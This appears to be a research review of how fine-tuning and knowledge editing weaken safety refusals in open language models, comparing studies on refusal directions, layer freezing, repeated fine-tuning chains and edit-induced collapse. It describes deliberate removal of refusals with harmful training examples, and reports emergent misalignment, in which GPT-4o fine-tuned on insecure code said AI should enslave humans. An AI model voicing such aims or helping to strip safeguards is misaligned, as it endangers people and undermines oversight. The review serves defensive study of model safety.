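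On this view, what safety training adds is a link between recognizing harm and refusing, and the link may be quite narrow. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations, known as the refusal direction. Roughly speaking, the further a prompt pushes the activations along it, the more likely the model is to refuse. Asif and Amiri use a small group of such directions. To see whether fine-tuning disturbs them, they calculated what share of each change in the activations lay along the refusal directions:

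interference = ‖part of the change along the refusal directions‖ / ‖whole change‖

A value of 0 would mean that fine-tuning did not change the refusal directions. During ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the value rose from 0.12 to 0.46 and the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. This correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other. Asif and Amiri's main experiment on these directions also used ten harmful training examples, so it is weaker evidence about harmless data.

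Guo and colleagues studied harmless data and place the damage near the model's output. They measured sharpness, which is how strongly a small change in the weights can affect a given behaviour. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness in part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before for refusal, but only 1.2 times as high for a science quiz. That could explain why the model loses refusals much faster than knowledge.

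They also copied the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one as it began to answer, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is limited evidence about where the damage is, because the last layer's activations already contain the results of all the earlier layers, so copying them transfers nearly everything the original model had computed about the request.

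If refusal depended on particular layers, a maintainer could freeze those layers and train the rest. Li, Yao and colleagues proposed this in 2025, after identifying a group of middle layers they called safety layers. Lee and colleagues tested the idea in October 2026 on six models from four families. They removed each model's refusals by training LoRA adapters on 100 harmful examples. Then they copied in activations from the original model, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusals came back. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they came back at about layer 15 of 32.

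Next, the researchers froze the first 18 layers and repeated the training. The model had originally refused 92–96% of the harmful requests, but now it refused at most 1%, about the same as with nothing frozen. The damage had moved, and refusals now came back only when the researchers copied in activations from layer 27 or 28. This time, the training had made larger changes to the unfrozen layers. Freezing also failed to preserve refusals in the other five models, although a second judge, which looked for unsafe content, found fewer harmful answers from all six.

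Freezing layers worked better when there was less harmful data. With the same 18 layers frozen, Llama kept its refusals after training on ten harmful examples and lost them by 25. It still refused 74–92% of the requests when 5% of a mixed training set was harmful, but only 8–14% when 15% was.

These results are more encouraging for a maintainer with harmless data than they first appear. Training on harmful examples directly rewards the model for complying with harmful requests, so it will change whatever layers are available to produce that compliance. Harmless examples don't provide this reward. Li, Yao and colleagues tested their method with ordinary instructions and found that it largely preserved refusals. Lee and colleagues show that the method fails when someone is trying to remove refusals, and that refusal has no fixed location in the network.

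### Why some harmless examples do more damage

Bach and colleagues sorted the examples in Dolly by the size of their gradients, which indicates how much each would change the model. They then trained on 3,000 examples from different parts of the list. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ASR rose from 3.2% to 15.1% with the largest-gradient examples, but only to 4.9% with those near the middle. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 2.1% to 18.4% and 5.8%, respectively. In further tests, the examples with the smallest gradients were safer still, but the models learned a little less from them.

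Most of the examples with large gradients had very short answers, such as the category a text belongs to. A chat model would normally reply in a sentence or two, so training it to give a single word requires a large change. A maintainer checking the data for dangerous content would have no reason to remove these examples.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* looks at the direction of the change instead. The researchers made one copy of a model less safe by training it on harmful answers and another safer with DPO. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gave them a danger direction and a safety direction. They then worked out how a training example z would change the weights, and scored it by

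risk(z) = Σ ( u · v_danger − u · v_safety )

Here u is the change to one weight matrix, and v_danger and v_safety are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, all scaled to length 1. The sum covers all the matrices the adapter changes. If u has a component of 0.3 along the danger direction and 0.1 along the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.2 to the score.

Short answers tend to produce large gradients, so without scaling the changes to the same length, short examples got high risk scores even when they weren't especially damaging. This partly conflicts with Bach and colleagues, who use gradient size as the warning sign. Both results could hold for their own data if short answers are risky on average but many individual ones are not.

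The same researchers tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights moved steadily along the danger direction but hardly at all along the safety direction. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply undoes safety training, which should move the weights backwards along the safety direction. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving fastest, then dropped below 1 when they were moving more slowly. A maintainer who tested the model early in training could therefore have wrongly concluded that the data were safe.

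The loss of safety may also depend on how closely the new data resembles the safety data, a link that *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* credits to Hsiung and colleagues (2025). New examples that look like the safety examples probably use the same parts of the network, so learning a different response to them could overwrite the refusals. An earlier study (He et al., 2024) picked out harmless examples that resembled harmful ones inside the model, and found that training on the harmless examples weakened safety.

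This could be an unexpected problem for maintainers who want to reduce over-refusal. If a volunteer trains a model on helpful answers to harmless questions it refuses, each example teaches it to answer something it used to refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when this kind of training also makes a model answer requests that really are harmful. Similarity is a less convincing explanation for the MedQA and school mathematics results, because those questions look nothing like typical safety data.

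### Changes beyond refusal

The choice of harmless fine-tuning examples can affect how truthful a model is as well as how often it refuses. Bach and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The model scored 50.2% after training on the examples with the smallest gradients and 42.5% after training on those with medium gradients.

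A more surprising case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. GPT-4o did not become misaligned in this way when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause.

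That data was not harmless in the way Alpaca is, and the result doesn't mean a medical fine-tune will make a model hostile. Still, it shows that a maintainer can't assume fine-tuning will change a model's behavior only on the subject of the training data. The model also still refused many harmful requests, so a test that measured only its attack success rate could have missed most of the change.

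## Does the loss build up when fine-tuning is repeated?

Models usually end up less safe after three rounds of harmless fine-tuning than after one. But the size of the change varies between rounds, and some rounds lower the attack success rate (ASR). The most detailed evidence comes from two 2026 studies that used almost the same training settings, but their results differ on how fast models lose safety and whether the order of the tasks matters.

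### Three tasks in six orders

In October 2026, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado published results for chains of three edits. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used three harmless tasks: completing Python code, summarizing German-language news and answering school science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and each model trained on them three times. They used LoRA adapters of rank 16 and merged each one into the weights before training the next. These runs included no safety examples or other protection.

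The researchers fine-tuned both models on the three tasks in all six possible orders. After each edit, they gave the model the same 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral fulfilled 52.1% of them and Llama 5.8%. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of requests fulfilled, after each edit.

| Order of tasks | Mistral, 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | Llama, 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits |
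|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Science, German, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| German, code, science | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, science, German | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| German, science, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, German | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
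| Mean | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |

All twelve chains ended with a higher ASR than the original model, and eight ended higher than they were after one edit. The researchers also ran the six orders on Gemma-2-9B, whose ASR rose from 2.1% to between 5.8% and 15.4%, with a mean of 8.5%. Llama and Gemma started a few points apart, but Llama ended about four times as high.

On average, the first edit did the most damage. Llama's mean ASR rose by 17.3 points with the first edit, 6.6 with the second and 3.8 with the third. Mistral's rose by 12.2 points with the first edit and 6.5 with the second, then fell by 2.1 with the third.

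The size of the loss also depends on the test. Across the six orders, Llama's mean ASR rose from 1.2% to 12.8% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and from 4.1% to 28.6% on the harmful part of OR-Bench.

A maintainer who tested only harmless uses could easily miss all this, because the third version would have looked like a clear improvement on the original. The models learned their tasks well. Llama's score for code completion rose from 7.3 to about 53, and later edits lowered the models' scores on earlier tasks by at most 2.3 points. The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. The original Llama refused 72.4% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, and the fine-tuned versions refused 12.3% on average.

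### The effect of task order

Llama's final ASR depended heavily on which task came last. It averaged 47.7% when the last task was science, 30.9% when it was German and 22.1% when it was code. Mistral's final ASR was also highest in the two task orders that ended with science.

When Llama was fine-tuned on the science questions first, its ASR rose only from 5.8% to 10.4%, the smallest first-step increase of the three tasks. The same data added 12.9 points in one order and 21.7 in the other when it came third, apparently because the earlier edits had left Llama easier to damage. A maintainer who tested the science data on the original model would have judged it nearly safe and underestimated its effect on a derivative that someone else had already fine-tuned.

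Mistral showed the opposite pattern. The Science dataset added 13.3 points when it came first and only 3.7 or 8.4 when it came third. So in these results, datasets did not consistently do more harm later in a chain.

Chance probably doesn't explain differences this large. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the first order with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The final ASR had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama, while the six orders on Llama range from 19.6% to 52.1%. However, they tested only one order this way on both models.

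The ASR fell in eight of the 24 second and third edits. Two of these drops were only two or three requests each out of 240 and could easily be noise. The largest drop was on Mistral, from 72.9% to 57.9%, or 36 fewer successful requests. Six of the eight drops came after training on code.

Other results in the study count against the idea that code training restored some of the refusals. The researchers gave the final models from the first three orders 60 harmful prompts from OR-Bench. Mistral had originally refused 72% of them, and the three fine-tuned versions refused 15% on average. The version whose HarmBench ASR fell to 57.9% was one of these three. Even if the other two refused nothing, it could have refused only about 45%, which is still far from the original model's behaviour.

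One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that fine-tuning a model to complete lines of Python makes it answer other requests badly. The judge would then count fewer answers as harmful even though the model was not refusing. If so, a later edit that improved the model's general writing could bring the harmful answers back.

### One edit or three on the same data

In the six orders, each further edit also adds a new task and 5,000 more examples, so they don't isolate the effect of repeated editing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ran a chain that used only code, splitting 5,000 examples into three parts and training and merging a separate adapter for each. The ASR rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, so a chain can weaken safety even without varied tasks.

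These chains can also be compared with the first edit in the orders that begin with code. That edit also used 5,000 code examples and 936 training steps in total, but in a single round of training.

| Model | Original ASR | One edit, 5,000 code examples | Three edits, about 1,667 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 59.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 30.4% | 28.7% |

For Llama, splitting the data made almost no difference. For Mistral, three small edits did about 10 points more damage than one large one. Returning to the original each year (a star) instead of building on the latest edit (a chain) may therefore help, but not necessarily. The comparison used one run per model and one kind of data, and the researchers did not design it to test this question.

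### Five domains in the SafeAnchor study

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, April 2026) reported much steeper losses. It proposes a way to protect safety during repeated fine-tuning and includes an unprotected chain for comparison. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code, and added finance and science in an extended run. Each domain had 5,000 examples and three passes through the data. They trained the same matrices as the October study, with the same adapter rank and learning rate, and averaged their results over five seeds.

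Instead of an ASR, they used a composite safety score out of 100, where higher is safer:

safety = [refusal rate + TruthfulQA + (100 − BBQ bias)] / 3

The refusal rate comes from 200 HarmBench requests. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ tests whether its answers rely on social stereotypes. The score began at 91.4 and fell to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9 over the five domains.

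The order of the domains barely mattered. The researchers tried all six orders of medicine, law and code, and the final scores ranged from 40.5 to 44.9. They also ran the first order on Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose score fell from 88.7 to 39.2.

The 91.4 average is questionable because it requires a surprisingly high TruthfulQA score for a 7-billion-weight model from 2023. The three parts must add up to 274.2, so even a model that refused every harmful request and showed no bias would need 74.2 on TruthfulQA. In experiments by Bach and colleagues, fine-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion weights scored only about 38 to 50. Those were different models, and researchers score TruthfulQA in more than one way, so 74.2 is not impossible.

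The fall to 24.9 is even harder to explain. The average dropped 66.5 points, so its three parts lost 199.5 points in total. Refusals could account for at most 100 of those, if the model went from refusing every request to refusing none. Truthfulness and lack of bias would have had to lose at least 99.5 points between them, after training on ordinary professional and scientific material.

The Llama-2 figures make more sense as plain refusal rates, and parts of the paper treat them that way. Guo, Wu and Yiu start from the same 91.4 when they calculate how far the refusal rate may fall before their method repairs the model. They also attribute the slower losses at the end to a floor of about 20 for HarmBench refusals. If the figures are refusal rates, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 8.6% to 56.4% after three edits and 75.1% after five.

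Under that reading, Mistral would have initially refused 88.7% of requests, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 fulfilled 52.1%, which leaves at most 47.9% refused. The composite formula doesn't fit their result either, because a refusal rate of 47.9% allows a score of at most 82.6, below the reported 88.7. The two teams used different requests and judges, and possibly different versions of Mistral, so the mismatch suggests a possible error but doesn't prove one.

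The results for the professional tasks are also odd. The extended table lists the same average, 62.7, after the first, second and third domains, although the model had learned only medicine after the first. The SafeAnchor results are reasonable evidence that safety keeps falling over several edits, but I would not rely on the exact size of each drop.

### Why the two studies disagree

The training settings were nearly identical, so they can't explain much of the disagreement. The starting models probably matter more. In the October study, the same three edits raised the mean attack success rate by 27.7 points on Llama-3 and by 6.4 on Gemma-2. Results for Llama-2 could differ from both by as much.

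The composite score could understate the effect of order because refusals make up only a third of it. If truthfulness and bias stayed the same, the 32.5-point range across orders on Llama-3 would shrink to 10.8 points on the composite, which is still more than twice the 4.4-point range in the SafeAnchor study.

The tasks may explain some of the remaining difference. A line of Python, a German summary and a science answer have very different forms, and the last one learned could strongly influence how the model answers anything else. Neither team ran the other's tasks to test this.

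A third set of experiments supports the order effect. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets in a row: Dolly's general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. In one version, they used a random fifth of each dataset and no protection, and Llama-3.1-8B's ASR averaged 31.9% over the chain. It averaged 7.8% when the medical questions came before the mathematics, and 15.5% when reading comprehension came second and mathematics last.

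With the full datasets and the original order, the average ASR over the four stages was 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. The standard deviation for Llama was 22.5 points, which the researchers attribute to differences between the stages. They don't list the ASR after each stage, so it's unclear whether it rose steadily in these runs. A spread that wide suggests large jumps between one edit and the next.

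### Longer chains and larger models

An older experiment with a longer chain found far less damage. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat on eight tasks in a row, with 5,000 examples each. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado later took their three tasks from these eight. To test safety, Wang and colleagues used 178 prompts asking for hateful content and had GPT-4 compare each answer with the original model's. GPT-4 rated most pairs as ties, and the researchers concluded that the training had left safety largely unaffected.

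*Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) reports that after full fine-tuning on all eight tasks, the 7-billion-weight model tied 98% of the comparisons and lost 2%. After LoRA training, it lost 14%. It won none in either case.

These results are less reassuring than they look. Hate speech is only one kind of harmful request, and fine-tuning weakens refusals of some kinds more than others. The models had also become much worse at following instructions. The LoRA version lost 94% of the comparisons on ordinary requests, so it may sometimes have failed to write hateful text because it could no longer follow instructions well.

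Wang and colleagues also ran the chain on a 13-billion-weight model, with similar safety results. Other evidence on models of this size covers only a single edit. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training models on another model's answers to make them more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The training made jailbreaks more likely to succeed, including in three larger models with 12 to 14 billion weights.

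Safety edits can also undo one another. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) applied three safety patches to Llama-2-7B in sequence, against toxic language, bias and harmful requests. The final model responded safely to 94% of the harmful requests, but its rate of toxic output had gone back up to 85%, from 43% with the toxicity patch alone. A community that fixes one safety problem at a time would therefore need to retest the earlier fixes after each new one.

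### From five edits to fifty

People sometimes describe repeated damage as compounding, like interest on a debt. In the simplest version, the model keeps the same share q of its safety score at every edit. After k edits, a score that began at s0 would be

sk = s0 × q^k

Another simple assumption is that each edit removes the same number of points, which gives a straight line. The SafeAnchor chain is long enough to test both assumptions, whatever its scores measure. Setting q to 0.771 and the straight-line loss to 13.3 points per edit makes both curves start and end at the reported values.

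| Number of edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Points lost in this edit | | 13.1 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Share kept in this edit | | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Constant share | 91.4 | 70.5 | 54.3 | 41.9 | 32.3 | 24.9 |
| Straight line | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 51.5 | 38.2 | 24.9 |

Neither a constant share nor a straight line fits the losses. The constant share is 7.8 points too low after the first edit and 7.2 too low after the second. The straight line is 7.9 points too high after the third. These errors are large compared with the reported standard deviations between seeds, which are about 2 points. The losses grew over the first three edits, which is why Guo, Wu and Yiu call them accelerating, and then shrank.

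The averages for Llama-3 show a different pattern. The share of harmful requests that it did not fulfil fell from 94.2% to 76.8% after the first edit, 70.3% after the second and 66.5% after the third. These shares were 0.82, 0.91 and 0.95 times the ones before them, so the average loss shrank with each edit.

Extrapolations from so few data points vary widely with the assumed pattern of loss. If each edit removed a constant share of the remaining score, the SafeAnchor score would be practically zero after fifty edits. If each edit removed the same amount, the score would reach zero during the seventh edit and −574 by the fiftieth, which is impossible. If there is a floor at about 20, the score would stay near 20.

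The long-term trend is just as uncertain for Llama-3. Its mean ASR rose by 3.8 points at the third edit, 0.58 times the rise at the second. The ASR would level off at about 39% if every later rise were 0.58 times the one before, but it would reach 100% at the 21st edit if every later edit added 3.8 points. Three edits are too few to distinguish between these patterns, and the results for individual orders of the edits differ from the mean by more than most of the rises between edits.

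The loss may also have a threshold. Peng and colleagues reported in 2024 that small random changes to a safety-trained model's weights have little effect on its refusals until they reach a boundary, where safety suddenly collapses. They call the region inside the boundary a safety basin. Bach and colleagues scored the basin's size by how well the model still refuses after such changes. One round of fine-tuning on 3,000 random examples from the Dolly dataset cut the score from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

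Both models kept most of their refusals after that round but could tolerate less further change to their weights. If this tolerance keeps shrinking with each round, a model could pass its safety test after several edits and fail badly after the next, even if that edit was no larger than the others. However, fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, and these measurements cover only one round.

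The number of edits is a crude measure of how much safety a model has lost. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ASR to 75.4% with a single edit on 100 examples. None of the three-edit chains on Llama-3-8B ended with an ASR that high, although the two studies used different harmful requests. To predict how safe a model would be after fifty edits, one would need to know the data, the order of the edits, the learning rates and how many weights each edit changed.

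The experiments also leave out much of what happens in a community. The chains in which safety was measured after each edit have three to five edits, on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, while some lineages on Hugging Face run to nearly 40 generations. In each experiment, one team made every edit, used the same settings throughout and knew its data was harmless. Volunteers working years apart would use different settings and prompt formats, and might quantize or merge the model between rounds of fine-tuning.

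## Can facts be rewritten in the weights for years without damage?

Knowledge editing may be a gentler way to keep a model current than repeated fine-tuning, because it targets single facts. The best editing methods of 2026 can write hundreds of thousands of facts into a model without breaking it, whereas many 2024 methods broke it within a few hundred edits. But the methods' developers mostly tested whether the new facts stuck and whether the model could still do ordinary language tasks, and rarely checked whether it still refused harmful requests.

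### How an editor changes one fact

The best-known methods, called locate-and-edit, treat part of the network as a lookup table. Each layer contains a feed-forward block that ends in a matrix W. When the model reads "France" in "The president of France is", the first part of the block produces a vector k, the key, which depends mainly on the subject. The matrix turns the key into another vector, the value:

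v = Wk

The value carries information about France to the later layers. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact in four steps:

1. Find a layer that matters for recalling facts.
2. Record the key k* that the subject produces there, and its current value v_old = Wk*.
3. Search for a value v_new that makes the model give the new answer.
4. Change W so that k* produces v_new and the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

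The last step has an exact solution:

ΔW = (v_new − v_old)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here ᵀ turns a column into a row, and C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys that ordinary text produces. C records which directions keys usually take, and its inverse steers the change away from them. The result is one column multiplied by one row, which makes it a rank-one update. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, replace C with the identity matrix, which gives a simpler form:

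ΔW = (v_new − v_old)k*ᵀ / ‖k*‖²

Suppose the layer has only a 2×2 matrix, W = [2 1; 0 3], where the semicolon separates the rows. The key for France is k* = (1, 0), so its current value is (2, 0). The search finds that v_new = (2, 4) would make the model name the new president. The difference is (0, 4) and ‖k*‖² = 1, so

ΔW = [0 0; 4 0] and W′ = [2 1; 4 3]

The new matrix gives (2, 4) for France, as intended. A key at right angles to it, (0, 1), still gives (1, 3). But suppose the key for Belgium is q = (0.6, 0.8). Its value was (2, 2.4) before the edit and is now (2, 4.8), although nobody meant to change anything about Belgium. In general, the value for q changes by

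(v_new − v_old) × (k* · q) / ‖k*‖²

which here is 0.6 times the intended change. For keys of equal length, that fraction is their cosine similarity.

In a real model the overlap between subjects is much smaller. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si et al., 2026) reports that keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have a similarity of about 0.04 between different subjects and 0.88 to 0.92 between different wordings of one fact. With the simpler formula, an edit would carry over almost fully to a reworded question, and about 4% of it would leak onto an unrelated subject. The leaks from 1,000 edits of similar size could total about 1.3 times a whole edit if they pointed in unrelated directions (0.04 × √1,000), or 40 times if they all pointed the same way.

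Editing several facts about one subject causes a different problem. France has nearly the same key whether the fact concerns its president or its prime minister, so the editor has to find one value that works for both. Liu, Si and colleagues found that the model lost the answer after a random shift of about 93 units in a value fitted to a single fact, but after only about 23 in one fitted to several. Rewording the prompt shifted the output by about 26, so a model could complete the sentence used for the edit and still fail when a user asked for the same fact in a question.

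### Many facts at once, and protected facts

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, writes a batch of facts together and spreads the change over several layers. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the target values as the columns of V, it sets

W′ = W + (V − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The term V − WK contains the gap between each target value and the current one. The inverse at the end balances the new facts against one another and against the keys of ordinary text, so MEMIT doesn't force every new fact to fit exactly.

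AlphaEdit, from Fang and colleagues in 2024, protects facts more strictly by projecting the change onto the null space of the knowledge to be preserved, so that ΔW gives zero for every protected key. In the example, protecting Belgium leaves only the direction at right angles to its key, (0.8, −0.6). The update that still gives France its new value is ΔW = [0 0; 4 −3]. Belgium's value stays at (2, 2.4), but the change has a norm of 5 instead of 4, and the key (0, 1) now gives (1, 0) instead of (1, 3). The example exaggerates the problem because two dimensions leave only one free direction. Keys at the corresponding point in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 entries, so many more directions are available, but each one that AlphaEdit protects leaves fewer for edits.

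### The collapses of 2024

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single ROME edit could ruin a model. After they edited GPT-J to state that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, it could no longer write coherent text. They then tested three models on single edits from CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false facts, and each model broke on some of them. When they applied these damaging edits in sequence, almost every combination of editing method and model collapsed within dozens of edits.

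The usual check for side effects, which tests whether unrelated facts stay the same, could miss this damage. One edit to GPT-2-XL changed the maker of a product from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model got a perfect score for leaving unrelated facts alone, yet scored 54.6% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense where guessing gives 50%. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was over 6,000. Yang and colleagues recommended perplexity as a warning sign because it tracked performance on other tasks and is quick to measure.

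*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage over longer sequences of edits. The base version of Llama-2-7B scored 45.9% on the MMLU knowledge test before editing. With ROME, it scored 0.1% after 100 edits. With MEMIT, it scored 44.3% after 100 edits and zero after 500. The near-zero scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because the models had started to return empty or random text. Two other methods, PMET and MEND, kept Llama-2 at about 46% for 1,000 edits, but PMET reduced Mistral-7B to zero within 20 edits.

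### Why the damage grows

Liu, Zhu and colleagues trace much of the collapse to the size of the edited matrix. Let ‖W‖² be the sum of its squared weights. With the simpler update formula, edit number n changes it as follows:

‖Wn‖² = ‖Wn−1‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k*‖²

In the first version of the France edit, the squared length of the value rose from 4 to 20, so ‖W‖² rose by 16, from 14 to 30. The matrix grows whenever new values are longer than old ones, which they usually are. A larger matrix also leads the search to longer values for the next edit, so the growth feeds itself and is roughly exponential. If each edit raised ‖W‖² by 0.5%, 1,000 edits would make ‖W‖ about 12 times as large.

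This pattern appeared when MEMIT was applied to Llama-3-8B and GPT-J. The ratio ‖Wn‖/‖W0‖ grew almost exponentially while the edits became less and less successful. After 500 edits, the edited layer's activations on 1,000 unrelated factual prompts had drifted far from their original values, so later layers were receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on.

Edits can also overwrite one another before the model collapses. In *MEMOIR*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits to Llama-3 with AlphaEdit and then retested the first 100. The model gave the new answer for only 71% of them.

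### Sequences of thousands of edits

MEMOIR avoids both problems by leaving W alone. It adds a second matrix, Wm, which starts at zero and holds all the edits:

output = Wa + Wm(m ⊙ a)

Here a is the key, and the mask m keeps some of its entries and sets the rest to zero (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). For Llama-3, the mask keeps 4,096 of the 14,336 entries. An edit changes only the columns of Wm that match the kept entries, so edits about different subjects overlap less. MEMOIR also stores each edit's mask. It compares each new prompt's mask with the stored ones and uses Wm only if one is similar enough.

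Wang and colleagues scored editing methods from 0 to 1 on edited facts, reworded questions and unrelated questions, then averaged the three scores. After 7,000 edits to Llama-3, MEMOIR averaged 0.92, AlphaEdit 0.01 and MEMIT 0.00. After 15,000 edits, MEMOIR still averaged 0.88.

Editing methods that add parts to the network would be less convenient for a community. As Li and colleagues point out, standard software for running models at scale doesn't support them. A file with ordinary weights is also easier to share, merge and quantize.

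Liu, Zhu and colleagues keep the ordinary file and stop the feedback instead. They make trial edits on the original model, measure the typical length of v_new, and rescale every later v_new to that length. On Llama-3, this delayed MEMIT's collapse only from about 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed at about 4,000 edits, now lasted through all 20,877 edits in the CounterFact stream.

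Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied another group of editors that survive long sequences. For each new fact, these editors record a key and a gradient, which shows how the layer's output should change. They then standardize both using a running mean m and standard deviation σ from all the edits so far:

z̃ = (z − m) / σ

The editor computes the weight change from the standardized numbers, with a penalty on large changes. Ma and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the updates then stay bounded and that updates for unrelated facts become nearly orthogonal. Early edits also help later ones by improving the running estimates. The researchers' own version, StableEdit, adds a warm-up period and fuller standardization.

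The table compares results on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, for versions of Llama-3-8B. All scores are percentages.

| Study | Method | Edits | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | AlphaEdit | 15,000, one at a time | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | MEMOIR | 15,000, one at a time | 87 | 78 | 98 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | AlphaEdit | 19,086, one at a time | 22.3 | 20.3 | 1.6 |
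| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Rescaled values | 19,086, one at a time | 93.2 | 88.3 | 32.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | AlphaEdit | 20,000, in batches of 100 | 86.1 | 81.2 | 26.3 |
| Ma and colleagues | StableEdit | 20,000, in batches of 100 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.2 |

In the last column, a score of 100 in the MEMOIR study means that the edits changed nothing, while the other two studies report the percentage of correct answers. The unedited model scored 32.1% in one of those two and 38.9% in the other. StableEdit therefore improved the answers to questions it was not supposed to affect, possibly because the edits also taught the model the answer style the test expects. The improvement is welcome, but it shows that the edits reached well beyond their targets.

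AlphaEdit did far better editing facts in batches than one at a time. The number of separate changes to the weights may matter more than the number of facts, though the three teams' settings also differed in other ways.

In one of the longest runs, Ma and colleagues made 500,000 edits to Llama-3 from WikiBigEdit, a record of real changes to the Wikidata database. The model then gave the new answer for 72.4% of the facts, compared with 24.9% before editing. They also tested sequences of up to 2 million edits on another dataset.

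StableEdit takes about 0.1 seconds per edit, so 500,000 edits would take around 14 hours. At that speed, a community could write all the current facts into the original model each year instead of adding edits to the previous year's version. It could then leave out outdated edits, such as the name of a president who has left office.

### What the edited models lose

A model can keep working after thousands of edits and still become less reliable. On CounterFact, Liu, Zhu and colleagues also tested facts closely related to the edited ones. Llama-3's score on these fell from 89.8% to 60.4% over the full sequence of edits, even with rescaled values. Models that had collapsed scored about 50%, so the edited model kept only about a quarter of its original lead over them.

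Editing a fact also doesn't reliably change the model's answers to questions that depend on it. After about 20,000 StableEdit edits, Mistral-7B gave the new answer for 78.9% of the facts but correctly answered only 37.2% of the questions that required combining facts. A user might get the right name for a new president but the wrong name for the president's spouse.

Both long-sequence studies that alter the original weights tested general ability mainly with GLUE, a set of fairly simple language tasks. StableEdit kept scores close to the original for 30,000 edits. But harder tests can reveal damage sooner. *FisherEdit* (2026), which covers sequences of up to 1,000 edits, reports noticeable drops for AlphaEdit on HumanEval, a programming test, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its own method held up better on both.

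### Safety after ordinary edits

None of the three long-sequence studies tests refusals in its main experiments. Wang and colleagues describe MEMOIR as a way to improve the safety of deployed models, but their closest test involved correcting false statements in biographies. MEMOIR's design is somewhat reassuring because a harmful request unrelated to any edit should go through only the original weights. However, one that resembles an edited prompt could still activate the added matrix.

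The 2024 study by Li and colleagues did include two safety tests: the misconceptions test TruthfulQA, and ToxiGen, which asks a model to judge whether statements are hateful. The researchers concluded that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. These are their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after ROME edits, in percent, next to its MMLU score:

| ROME edits | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
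| 0 | 45.2 | 30.2 | 51.8 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 29.1 | 48.7 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 49.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 29.7 | 51.4 |

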